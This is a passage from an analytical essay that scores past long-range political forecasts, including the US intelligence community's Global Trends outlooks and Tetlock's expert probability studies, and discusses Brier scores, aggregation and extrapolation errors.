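The 2010 outlook stated its growth forecast openly, and the forecast was about right even with the 2008 crash included, because the earlier boom had been strong and world output recovered in 2010 after shrinking in 2009. A 2012 Townhall column was therefore too harsh when it argued that the crash had made almost every prediction for 2010 wrong because the outlook had assumed continued growth without stating or examining that assumption. The crash also had little to do with the failed forecasts about North Korea and the Palestinians.

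The Asian financial crisis is stronger evidence against the outlook. Thailand's currency collapsed in July 1997, and Indonesia asked the International Monetary Fund for help in October. When the Council reissued *Global Trends 2010* in November, it added that the year's events had "buttressed" its judgments. The text still forecast sustained growth in East Asia and gave Indonesia as an example of a new centre of economic power. Indonesia's economy shrank by about 13% in 1998. *Global Trends 2010* was right that Indonesia would probably face the region's most difficult change of leader, and President Suharto resigned in May 1998 after three decades in office. But the Council's choice not to predict surprises doesn't excuse the economic forecast, because the crisis had begun four months before publication.

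The 2000 outlook made the opposite mistake by projecting a boom. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Washington Times (2012) that the most common fault in such reports is to treat current conventional wisdom as a blueprint for the long term. The newspaper's example was the Council's forecast, made at the end of the long late-1990s expansion, that growth would return to 1960s rates.

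### Saddam Hussein's fall

*Global Trends 2010*, published in 1997, predicted that Saddam would be gone by 2010 and that the question would then be whether a modern, secular government followed. It did not mention an American invasion. Saddam was 60 and had already survived a lost war, a rebellion and several plots, so a forecaster could expect him to go sooner or later without any special knowledge of Iraq. If a ruler like him has a 5% chance each year of dying or losing power (an invented but modest figure), the chance over 13 years is 1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 49%, so correctly predicting his departure shows little skill.

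The forecasters also worked for the government that made the forecast come true. According to Pavgi's *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015*, the Council still thought in 2000 that Iraq might develop a nuclear weapon by 2015 and, in some scenarios, test a missile able to reach the United States. In 2002 it wrongly estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. President George W. Bush used that claim to justify the invasion, so the Council's error helped bring about an outcome it had correctly forecast.

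### Terrorism and the Hart-Rudman warning

*Global Trends 2015*, the 2000 outlook, said that some terrorists would try to use chemical or biological weapons "against the United States itself". It also expected Afghanistan to remain "a haven for Islamic radicals and terrorist groups". The Washington Times called the September 2001 attacks the outlook's biggest miss, and incorrectly wrote that the Council had not mentioned the possibility of a terrorist attack on American soil.

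But a reader could easily have missed the warning. The Council scattered it among passages on cyber attacks, long-range missiles and sabotage of power and telephone networks. When it predicted how terrorism would spread, it listed American military and diplomatic buildings abroad first, then American companies and citizens. It did not say how likely an attack at home was compared with any of these.

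The US Commission on National Security/21st Century was much more direct. The Defense Department had set up this 14-member panel, usually called the Hart-Rudman Commission after its chairmen, former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman. In September 1999, two years before the September 11 attacks, its outlook to 2025, *New World Coming*, warned that "Americans will likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers."

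The grade is *right*, and reading "likely" as 65% gives a Brier score of (1 − 0.65)² ≈ 0.12. Part of the forecast was easy to get right, because a truck bomb had killed six people at the World Trade Center in 1993, and a single death would have made the first half of the sentence true. The commission also had a different kind of attack in mind, as it wrote about weapons of mass destruction and mass disruption, whereas the hijackers used knives and airliners.

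Even so, the commission's one-sentence forecast was more useful than the Council's longer discussion because it named an event, a place and a possible scale, and readers could see what it implied. In early 2001 the commission proposed a new agency to protect the country from attack. Congress created a similar department in 2002, after the September 11 attacks.

### Were the population forecasts safer?

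*Global Trends 2015* divided its judgments into two classes. It said readers could have fairly high confidence in those on population and natural resources, because they extended existing trends and dealt with "natural phenomena". It called those on economic growth, governance and conflict "more speculative", because they depended on what societies and governments would decide. The figures below come from the first, higher-confidence class.

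| Forecast for 2015 | Level in 2000, as published | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 6.1 billion | 7.2 billion | About 7.4 billion |
| India's population | 900 million | Over 1.2 billion | About 1.3 billion |
| Russia's population | 146 million | As low as 130–135 million | About 144 million, without Crimea |
| South Africa's population | 43.4 million | 38.7 million | About 55 million |
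| World oil demand, barrels a day | 75 million | Over 100 million | About 95 million |
| World gas consumption | Not stated | More than double | Up about 45% |

The forecast of world population was only about 3% too low. That total is easy to predict because roughly three-quarters of the people alive in 2015 had already been born by 2000, and migration between countries doesn't change it.

Neither advantage fully applies to a single country. The Council expected AIDS to shrink South Africa's population by nearly five million, but the population grew by more than ten million. Drugs that kept patients alive had existed since 1996 but cost over $10,000 a year. In February 2001, two months after the outlook appeared, an Indian company offered them for about $350. South Africa's government resisted supplying them until 2004, but by 2015 more than three million people were taking them. Large numbers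 of immigrants also arrived, many from Zimbabwe. The population forecast therefore depended on drug prices, politics and migration as much as any judgment about governance did.

The Council made a similar mistake about Russia's population. It relied on Russian experts who projected recent birth and death rates forward, but both rates improved and immigrants replaced some of the loss. Its political forecast was better. It expected Russia to drift towards authoritarianism, though not to the Soviet extreme, and gave reasons that still look sound: President Putin's preference for control from Moscow, public support for it, and the lack of a national opposition.

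Political judgments were still less reliable overall. The Council correctly expected the European Union to add at least ten members, and 13 joined. It also thought a free trade area covering all of the Americas was likely, but the talks collapsed in 2005. It expected the Pakistani government's control to shrink to the Punjab and Karachi, which did not happen, and it again predicted a Palestinian state. So the authors' distinction is valid for world totals, which change slowly, but it overstates the reliability of country projections that assume people will keep behaving as they have.

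Some of the starting figures were also wrong. India's population had passed one billion in May 2000, so the published figure was already at least 100 million too low. *Global Trends 2010* predicted that about half the world would live in cities by 2010, "compared with one-third today". Half did, but the share was already about 45% in 1997, so it rose by about six percentage points rather than the predicted 17.

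### What consensus drafting does to a forecast

Combining many opinions should improve a forecast, and with numbers it does. If several experts give probabilities for the same event, the average of their Brier scores equals the score of their average forecast plus the variance of their forecasts:

average of (qᵢ − o)² = (q̄ − o)² + variance of the qᵢ,

where qᵢ is each expert's probability, q̄ is the average and o is the outcome. The variance can't be negative, so the average forecast always scores at least as well as the experts do on average.

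In 1996 North Korea was starving and its founder had died two years earlier, so high estimates of the chance that the country would be transformed were common. Suppose one expert put that chance at 90% and another at 30%. The transformation did not happen, so their Brier scores (squared errors, where lower is better) are 0.81 and 0.09, an average of 0.45. Their average forecast, 60%, scores 0.36. But a drafting group that leans towards the first expert drops the disagreement and states the outcome as a certainty. The Council wrote that the next 15 years "will witness the transformation of North Korea". If "will" means 95%, that forecast scores 0.90, which is worse than either expert.

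Drafters can also preserve a disagreement by including every side of it. In 2000 the Council wrote that pressures on China's government would challenge its legitimacy "and perhaps its survival", and then that China "need not be overwhelmed". It described a disintegrating China and an aggressive one as extremes, with a more common view among experts in between. Each expert could find their own opinion in this passage, but no outcome could have shown it to be wrong. The Council also named China as one of eight subjects too tough to predict with confidence. The list, which included Russia, India, Japan, the Middle East and the global economy, covered much of what a reader would have wanted to know.

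Agreement is also weaker evidence when everyone has been reading the same things. Thirteen conferences with people from the same universities, agencies and research institutes are not 13 independent checks. In 1997 it was common to expect an Asian boom, and in 2000 a long global one. Either expectation could go through every stage of drafting without anyone involved strongly doubting it.

The Hart-Rudman Commission's 14 members also had to agree on a text, yet they wrote a blunt forecast. The commission had been asked what the country should prepare for, so it had reason to include an unwelcome possibility even if some members doubted it. The Council in 1997 asked what was most likely, and its rule against surprises made it hard for a dissenter to argue for including one.

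### What reviewers found

The Council was the first to review its 1997 judgments, and wrote in *Global Trends 2015* that it had spent four years testing them in briefings and conferences. It admitted missing the financial crisis of 1997–98 and giving too little weight to globalisation, technology, governance and the effect of American dominance on other countries. This was more candid than most forecasters have been, but the Council described how its opinions had changed without listing which claims were on course. Some of the corrections also relied heavily on recent news. The Council had said little about AIDS in 1997, but in the new report it made its outlook for Africa "even more dire" because of the disease, which led to the mistaken figure for South Africa.

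Before writing its fifth outlook, the Council commissioned an academic study of the first four and summarised the findings in *Track Record of Global Trends Works*. The reviewers thought the Council "correctly foresaw the direction of the vectors: China up, Russia down", but had tended to underestimate the rate of change. China's power in particular had grown faster than the Council expected in each edition. In 2000, the Council reported that many experts thought China could sustain growth of 7% or more. At 7% a year, China's economy would have been 2.8 times its 2000 size by 2015, but it quadrupled.

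The "Russia down" forecast deserves less credit. Russia's economy nearly doubled in real terms between 1997 and 2012, slightly outpacing the world economy. Russia fell far behind China, but when the reviewers wrote, Russia was not the weak and shrinking country described in the early outlooks.

The reviewers also criticised the Council for assuming that the United States would remain central without examining what would happen if it did not, and for paying too little attention to ideology and to crises. In the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* (2012), its chairman, Christopher Kojm, nevertheless described the review as positive overall. The review's overall verdict rests mainly on the direction of change, the easiest thing to get right. A reader who knew only that China would rise, for example, could not tell whether to expect a challenger in 2015 or in 2050.

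Horowitz and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgment, were more sceptical in a *Foreign Policy* article that The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) excerpts. They doubted that anyone could forecast 15 to 20 years ahead much better than chance. They praised the analysts' work but asked for explicit probabilities that could be tested later. They thought the Council should experiment even if it was 80% or 90% sure that no improvement was possible, because governments make decisions worth billions on such judgments and a very small gain in accuracy would repay a research budget of a few million.

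A reply in Duck of Minerva's *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012) questioned whether accuracy is the right measure, because a government that acts on a forecast may change the outcome. This objection is serious, as the fall of Saddam illustrates, but the Council could meet much of it by giving separate probabilities for different US policies. The writer also suggested that such outlooks reveal more about the present than the future, and feared that precise numbers would give officials unfounded faith in them. That fear seems to me misplaced here, because "will witness" already conveyed more confidence than almost any percentage would have.

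In *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (Political Science Quarterly, 2022), intelligence scholar James Wirtz and former CIA analyst Roger George found that several analytical biases had shaped the outlook for 2025. They also complained that, 25 years after the series began, scholars and practitioners had spent little time working out why some long-range forecasts succeed and others miss important developments altogether.

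### "Not a set of predictions"

The Council usually answers critics by saying that the outlooks exist to help officials plan. David Gordon, a main author of the 2000 edition, told Pavgi that it was meant to explore "likely and potential changes" and was never meant as a set of predictions. In 2012 the Council called predicting the future "an impossible feat", and in the seventh edition of *Global Trends* it said its goal was not to offer a specific prediction of the world in 2040.

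This defense has some merit. Horowitz and Tetlock themselves thought the exercise worthwhile even if it barely improved foresight, because it puts analysts in touch with outsiders and makes policymakers step back from daily business (quoted in Giddy Minds, 2012). But the first outlook set out to describe the political world as it "will appear in the year 2010", and the disclaimers became stronger as the early target dates passed. Gordon also took credit for "the fundamental thing that we got right", the rise of China, but if the outlooks are not predictions, their successes shouldn't count either.

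Accepting the reply also means accepting that a statement in these outlooks is not good evidence that an event will happen. Officials who want to know the likelihood of a war or a treaty would need to look elsewhere or ask the Council for a numerical probability.

Planners most need to hear about unlikely events that would do great damage, and the 1997 edition deliberately left these out. The 2000 edition was better. It described a sustained American downturn that could shake financial markets around the world, which is roughly what happened in 2008, although in its scenario the downturn began with foreign investors losing confidence and not with American mortgages. It also listed a collapse of the alliance between the United States and Europe. It gave neither event a probability, so an official with the budget to prepare for only one had no way to choose between them.

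## Expert probabilities checked after up to 25 years

Most of the forecasts graded so far were made in words, so they could be graded no more precisely than "right" or "wrong". One study collected numerical probabilities from experts over much the same years. Tetlock published the first results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, and the last of the 25-year forecasts in a follow-up came due in 2022.

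### Tetlock's twenty-year study

Tetlock recruited 284 people from politics, universities, business and journalism. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* reports that he had analysed more than 82,000 of their predictions by 2003, while *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) puts the total at about 28,000. Both figures could be right if the first counts probabilities and the second counts questions, since a typical question had three possible answers, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25% (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). Experts rated the likelihood of each answer from 0 to 10.

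Each expert answered questions about four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. This let Tetlock compare specialists in a topic with generalists, who were well educated but worked on something else. He also compared both groups with simple rules. One gave every possible answer the same probability, and another always predicted more of the same.

The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did best. Specialists struggled to outperform generalists, and both were overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events experts gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time.

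The averages conceal a large difference in accuracy between two kinds of expert, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs and foxes. The names come from a line of Greek poetry, made famous by Isaiah Berlin, which says that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs applied one idea to every subject and often called outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many sources and were more willing to say "maybe". Gardner and Tetlock report that hedgehogs did much worse than random guessing, while foxes did better than random guessing and sometimes beat the extrapolation rule. Political ideology, qualifications and access to secret information made no such difference.

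This finding counts against forecasters like Waltz, who used a single theory to predict the future of Europe, Japan and NATO. But it describes an average over many people, and a forecaster whose one theory happens to fit the period can do very well.

In a 2007 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan praised Tetlock's book but argued that it was too hard on experts in general. Tetlock had deliberately left out "dumb questions", which Caplan thought made the test too hard for experts and too easy for chimpanzees (random guessers). The objection has some merit, because easy questions, such as whether Norway will build a nuclear weapon within five years, would have widened the experts' lead over random guessing. The experts' narrow margin over chance therefore applies to questions on which informed people could disagree, and is a poor measure of how much experts know.

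### Did it prove that forecasting fails after five years?

Many readers concluded from the book that experts know nothing useful about the future, or at least about anything more than five years away. Michael Gove, a British politician who campaigned to leave the European Union in 2016, cited it as a reason to doubt the experts who opposed leaving. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that this was "a somewhat dangerous misreading of the book".

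In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the accuracy of expert predictions in Tetlock's research had "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser checked the scores for Open Philanthropy and found a much smaller decline than he had expected. Forecasts no better than chance would have accounted for none of the variation in outcomes. Specialists' short-term forecasts accounted for about 16% of it and their long-term forecasts for about 13%, while the share for generalists fell from about 14% to about 13%.

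"Long-term" in these figures also usually meant three to five years. Only a few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year forecasts had come due by 2005, so the book could not show whether forecasting works over long periods.

### The forecasts that came due in 2022

The evidence on longer periods comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They scored two sets of questions about things that change slowly, which Tetlock had asked as a sideline to the main project. They chose topics where between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years, so that the questions would be neither too hard to answer, such as who will be president in 25 years, nor too easy, such as whether Iceland will have nuclear weapons.

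In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion. Most candidates were states, but some were terrorist groups. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered the same question about a slightly different list of 21. They also answered 40 questions about whether a region would break away from a state or the boundary between two states would move. Every forecaster gave separate probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

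Fifteen of the forecasters counted as specialists on nuclear proliferation. The four in 1988 said they had spent a good part of their careers on it, and the 11 in 1997 had written about it. Nine of the 1997 group were specialists on borders and secession. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

Of the 42 proliferation questions, five ended in a declared nuclear power within 25 years, a base rate of 12%. Of the 40 border questions, nine ended in a change, a base rate of 23%. The table shows the average Brier scores (lower is better). A forecaster who always gave 0% would have a score equal to the base rate.

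| Topic and period | Base rate | Score for always giving the base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Proliferation, all periods | 8% | 0.07 | 0.057 | 0.034 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
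| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Borders, all periods | 15% | 0.13 | 0.092 | 0.097 |

The base rate is hard to beat here because the researchers calculated it from what happened later. Nobody in 1997 could have known that 23% was the right figure for borders. Over 25 years, specialists and generalists both still beat the base rate on both topics. Specialists did clearly better than generalists on proliferation, while generalists did very slightly better on borders.

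Error grew faster on borders, by 0.005 a year compared with 0.002 for proliferation. Part of any such growth is unrelated to the forecasters, because outcomes become harder to guess as more events happen, and even the base-rate forecast does worse. Between the 5-year and 25-year questions, the base-rate forecast's error rose by 0.08 on both topics. The border forecasters' error rose slightly more, by 0.09. The proliferation specialists' error rose by only 0.03, so their lead over the base rate grew.

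### What the specialists could tell apart

Specialists did better on proliferation mainly because of their resolution, their ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happened. Dividing resolution by uncertainty gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for. It is zero for someone who always gives the base rate, and 100% for someone whose probabilities separate the two kinds of case perfectly. With the scores that Tetlock and colleagues report, the shares are

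- proliferation, specialists: 0.046/0.078 ≈ 59%
- proliferation, generalists: 0.023/0.076 ≈ 30%
- borders, specialists: 0.033/0.128 ≈ 26%
- borders, generalists: 0.038/0.128 ≈ 30%

If probabilities are well calibrated, as the specialists' nearly were, a share of 59% means that forecasting with them instead of the base rate alone would remove 59% of the squared error. It does not mean that the specialists were right 59% of the time. All four shares are well above the 13% to 16% in Tetlock's book. The most likely reason is that slow-moving questions are easier. More careful thought probably doesn't explain the difference, because these forecasters had less time to think than Tetlock's did.

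When generalists gave proliferation a chance above 50%, they were wrong 45% of the time, compared with 23% for specialists. Excluding forecasts of exactly 50%, specialists also gave a chance above 50% to 74% of the cases where proliferation occurred, while generalists did so for only 41%. On borders, forecasts above 50% were wrong at similar rates, 24% for specialists and 27% for generalists, but both groups gave less than 50% to nearly two-thirds of the changes that took place.

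(The overall share of forecasts on the right side of 50% looks more impressive, at 94% to 96% for proliferation and about 90% for borders. But always answering "no" would have achieved about 92% and 85%.)

Specialists overestimated proliferation by one percentage point on average and generalists by three. Over 25 years, the overestimates grew to four and six points, respectively. Specialists were closer, even though Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that they would exaggerate the dangers they studied, since alarm makes their knowledge look more valuable. Both groups underestimated border changes by two or three points. Neither result fits Tetlock's claim, in the 2017 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. The forecasters overestimated proliferation most at 25 years and underestimated border changes even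 at five.

### Why knowledge helped with bombs and not with borders

*Futures & Foresight Science* published the study and three commentaries on it. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast argued that nuclear weapons are so technical that an attentive newspaper reader can miss important facts and underestimate how hard the weapons are to build. Border disputes require less technical knowledge, so generalists can follow them about as well as specialists.

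The political scientist Daniel Treisman offered a more general account, which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues summarise in their reply, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. On his account, expertise should help most when an event's causes are regular enough for specialists to predict it, but not so regular that everyone can. A state needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can check for each. Borders change for reasons that differ from case to case, and few people know the politics of Sudan, Quebec and the Caucasus equally well.

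Treisman's own research suggests that the effect of economic development on democracy is easier to forecast over long periods than short ones. That pattern may hold across many countries but still be little help to someone like Rowen, who wanted to predict when one country would become democratic.

Etel Solingen, a scholar of nuclear proliferation, thought that the generalists had reasoned like structural realists, who believe that states must provide for their own security and so expect rich countries with dangerous neighbours to want nuclear weapons. The average 25-year forecasts somewhat support her interpretation.

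| Country | Specialists | Generalists | Declared and tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes, 1998 |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes, 2006 |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes, 1998 |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Germany | 6% | 5% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |
| South Korea | 5% | 10% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

Generalists gave a higher probability than specialists to six of the eight states that structural realism singles out. (The eighth is Egypt, at 4% and 8%.) But they also gave twice the probability that specialists did to the 12 other candidates (8% against 4%), which the theory gives no special reason to worry about. A simpler explanation is that generalists knew less about every country, so their forecasts were too low for the likely cases and too high for the unlikely ones.

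The specialists gave Germany and Japan each about one chance in 20 of acquiring nuclear weapons over 25 years. By contrast, Mearsheimer thought in 1990 that Germany would want them if the superpowers withdrew, and Waltz expected in 2000 that Japan's inhibitions about them would fade. One of the specialists explained in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred them. This forecaster worried about South Asia, where India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring", and thought North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested within about a year, and North Korea tested after nine years.

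### How risk adds up over 25 years

Forecasting over several periods also takes some arithmetic. If an event has a chance f of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

The chance of getting through one period without the event is (1 − f), and raising it to the power T gives the chance of getting through all T periods. At 1% a year, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63.4%. Adding the yearly risks gives 100%, which is too high, and averaging them gives 1%, which is far too low.

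A forecaster who gives an event 20% over five years should therefore give it 1 − 0.8² = 36% over ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% over 25. Tetlock and colleagues checked whether people did this. Forecasts rose with the length of the period, by an average of four percentage points between 5 and 10 years and another eight between 10 and 25. They differed from the formula by about eight points on average, slightly less than from simple addition. Most people who began at 10% or more raised their estimates too little, as if anchored to their first estimate. Proliferation specialists came closest to the formula.

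Tetlock and colleagues mostly treat the shortfall as an error, and mention that the risk might not have been constant. There is another reason to raise an estimate more slowly than the formula does. Suppose that a forecaster gives 20% because a country has an even chance of being at high risk, with a 40% chance of breaking up every five years, or at no risk at all. The right forecast for 25 years is then

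0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) ≈ 46%,

not 67%, because five quiet years would be evidence that the country was safe. The border questions behaved like this as a group. Ten per cent of them ended in a change within five years. If all 40 had carried that same risk in every five-year period, 41% would have ended in a change after 25 years, but only 23% did. The formula is correct for a risk that the forecaster knows and that stays the same, and it sets too high a figure when much of the doubt is about how large the risk is.

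### The gain from averaging

The average of several forecasts always scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average. To find out how much better, Tetlock and colleagues drew 500 random groups of each size, combined the probabilities within each group and scored the result. Larger groups usually did better, but each extra member helped less than the one before. The gain was largest for the 25-year forecasts. The combined forecast also beat most of the individuals, which does not follow from the arithmetic. For questions about borders, averaging generalists worked slightly better than averaging specialists.

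Tetlock and colleagues compared the simple average with a more elaborate method, which starts from the base rate and estimates how much separate information each forecaster adds. If ten people each have a different good reason to think an event likely, the combined probability should be higher than any one person's. The elaborate method did best over 5 and 10 years, and the simple average did slightly better over 25. They suggest that people have useful private knowledge about the next decade, while their disagreements about the next 25 years are mostly noise, which averaging removes.

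That explanation is plausible, but the comparison somewhat favored the elaborate method, which used base rates the researchers had calculated from the outcomes. A forecaster in 1997 would have had to guess them. The simple average needs no base rates and still did better at the longest range, so it is the safer choice for anyone combining 25-year forecasts today.

### Near misses and the war that did not happen

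Because the scores might depend on a few close calls, Tetlock and colleagues changed some of the outcomes and scored everything again. The change that they and the colleagues they consulted found most plausible was an Iranian bomb before 2022. This would have made the specialists look slightly better, because they had given Iran a slightly higher chance of getting one than generalists had. The size of their advantage (the average gap between the groups, divided by how much the gap varied from question to question) would have risen from 0.40 to 0.43. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had also got the bomb, everyone's scores would have been much worse and the advantage would have shrunk to 0.36. On border questions, counting Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan as having broken away made little difference.

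In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, proliferation specialists said 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, compared with 13% and 18% for generalists. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had used one before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 over the two periods against 0.73 for generalists.

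The two groups gave similar estimates, about 30% over 50 years and 40% over 100 years. Their estimates depended far more on their beliefs about deterrence than on their expertise. People who thought deterrence was fragile gave much higher estimates than people who thought it was robust, with a correlation of −0.77 at 100 years. A quarter-century without nuclear war cannot show which view is right, because it was the more likely outcome under either.

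Brier scores are also a poor way to judge warnings of catastrophe. If a war happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.980, and one who gave it 0.1%, a tenth of the probability, scores 0.998. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for such events. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The two forecasters would score 4.6 and 6.9, so it penalises the second one's greater complacency much more than the Brier score does.

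### Skeptics, meliorists and a very small sample

Tetlock and colleagues describe a wider debate between skeptics, who think long-range political forecasting is futile, and meliorists, who think it works on some topics and for some people. They count their results as evidence for the meliorists but warn against drawing sweeping conclusions. They also list most of the study's weaknesses themselves.

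The worst of these problems is the small number of events. All the evidence on successful proliferation comes from three countries. Seven of the nine border changes involved Ethiopia, Russia or Serbia, so the nine were not separate pieces of evidence either. The significance test for the specialists' advantage treated 126 combinations of country, year and period as independent, even though most countries appeared six times, so its result (a probability below 0.1% that the gap was due to chance) overstates the strength of the evidence. The 15 specialists also shared much of their reasoning, so the study may have tested one community's common opinion more than the judgment of 15 people.

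Forecasters answered in steps of ten percentage points and were told to enter zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. This barely affects the Brier scores, because rounding 4% down to zero adds only 0.0016 to a forecaster's expected score. But it means we can't tell from the study whether anyone could distinguish a 4% risk from a 0.4% one, which is an important difference for nuclear weapons.

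Skeptics can also object that the questions were easy. Anyone who read a good newspaper in 1997 could rule out Sweden and Brazil, and perhaps the specialists just did so with more confidence. Tetlock and colleagues reply that specialists also did better on the hard cases alone, whether these are only the three countries that went nuclear or also include Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. The test limited to the three countries that went nuclear is weak, because whoever gives the highest probabilities scores best. The false-alarm rates are better evidence, because specialists gave high probabilities more selectively than generalists did, and mostly to the right countries.

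The choice of topics is harder to defend. Tetlock and colleagues admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Over half the individual forecasts were about borders, where expertise gave no advantage. Specialists did better only on the other topic, and a skeptic can fairly say that this may have been luck.

Tetlock and colleagues propose that skeptics and meliorists place bets beforehand, so that neither side can explain away every result. In their example, skeptics expect specialists to have no advantage beyond five years, give or take 0.1, and meliorists expect an advantage of 0.20, give or take 0.15. If both bets follow bell curves, the 0.40 found for proliferation is about 800 times as probable under the meliorists' bet. If the skeptics had allowed for a spread of 0.2, it would be only about four times as probable. Because the ratio depends so heavily on the spread,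 each side has to state its uncertainty in advance. The border result, however, favours the skeptics, and the example bets were invented after the results were known.

Poast raised a different objection, that a good theory predicts what will happen under given conditions, and a bare probability hides those conditions. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary forecasters in 1997. One thinks North Korea has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of getting the bomb by 2007. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 20% chance of getting the bomb. Both therefore put the chance that North Korea survives and gets the bomb at 18%, and both get the same poor score when it does. The score doesn't show that the first forecaster was badly wrong about the regime's survival but right about its intentions, which a government would have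 wanted to know.

Mearsheimer's forecast that Europe would become violent if NATO dissolved cannot be scored, because NATO did not dissolve. Poast goes too far in calling the forecast "actually quite accurate" on those grounds. Asking for conditional probabilities makes forecasts more useful but leaves fewer of them to score.

The study may understate what people can do because conditions were hurried. In tournaments on near-term questions, training improved accuracy by roughly 8% to 12%, and selecting the best forecasters improved it by 25% to 40%. Nobody has shown that either works over 25 years. In their reply to the commentators, Tetlock and colleagues suggest a new tournament to test this, with forecasts made in 2024 and final scores in 2049.

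## Errors the forecasts had in common

A forecast can be wrong even if the reasoning behind it was sound. Faulty reasoning is a better explanation than bad luck if forecasts in separate cases miss in the same direction, or if the forecaster left out evidence available at the time.

### Trend extrapolation

Bobby W., a CIA analyst, argues in *The Limits of Prediction* (2019) that intelligence analysts do well when they extend current trends, and that this success gives them false confidence that things will carry on as before. Even the most seasoned analysts are "throwing darts" when they have to forecast a break in a trend or change over a long period.

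In 1983, the CIA's director set up a panel to study the judgments that had preceded major surprises. The panel blamed the worst failures on forecasts of a single outcome and a "prejudice toward continuity". But it looked only at cases where something unexpected had happened, so it left out all the analysts who had correctly expected no change. A reviewer needs a full set of forecasts to establish a bias towards continuity. In Tetlock's 25-year study, forecasters slightly underestimated border changes but overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, so they had no general bias towards continuity.

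Extrapolation went wrong in the 1990s in three ways. One was to project a growth rate after the conditions that produced it had changed. In *The Coming Anarchy* (1994), the best-known pessimistic forecast of the decade, the American journalist Robert Kaplan wrote that Ivory Coast's 13.5 million people would become 39 million by 2025. He apparently compounded the current growth rate of 3.6% for 30 years:

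13.5 × 1.036³⁰ ≈ 39.0.

The population in 2025 was about 33 million, which implies growth of 3.0% a year. Kaplan's error was avoidable, because he had himself explained why the population had grown so fast. A cocoa boom had drawn workers from all over West Africa, until between a third and a half of the population was foreign, and cocoa prices had then fallen in the 1980s. He knew the boom was over but still used the growth rate from a period of heavy immigration. The National Intelligence Council made a similar error in its forecast for South Africa by assuming that most people with AIDS would go untreated.

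Another error was treating a correlation across countries as a timetable for one country, as Rowen did with income and freedom in China. His four failed forecasts all concern China, so they are closer to one failure than four, and one country can't show whether he was wrong or unlucky. A fair test would count how many of the countries that passed his income threshold while unfree became freer within 20 years. If most did, Rowen was unlucky with China. Przeworski and Limongi's disputed study came close to this test, and its result counts against him.

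Pessimists made the same mistake. Kaplan relied heavily on the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon, who linked shortages of water, cropland, forests and fish to civil violence. In a passage that Isegoria reproduces, Kaplan reported Homer-Dixon's view that these shortages would also produce military-style "hard regimes", with Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria among the most likely candidates. Homer-Dixon thought signs of democracy in these countries were probably superficial. Within five years Indonesia had held free elections and Nigeria's generals had handed power to an elected president, while Brazil remained a democracy.

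The remaining common error was predicting the right direction of change but the wrong speed. Reviewers of the *Global Trends* series found that China's power grew faster than the Council had expected in each of the first four editions. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, all four would be in the same direction 2 × 0.5⁴ = 12.5% of the time. The editions also covered overlapping years of the same boom, so this pattern is only weak evidence of bias.

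In several cases, economies changed faster than forecast and politics changed more slowly. Rowen, Waltz and the Council all underestimated China's economic growth, while Rowen expected political freedom in China too early and Layne expected a multipolar world too early. The Soviet collapse is a large exception. Bobby W.'s explanation for both is that pressure builds gradually and visibly, but the break comes in a single moment that no technique can date. A forecaster who sees the pressure building can still give the probability of a break in each of several periods, instead of naming a year.

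### Were the forecasters too optimistic?

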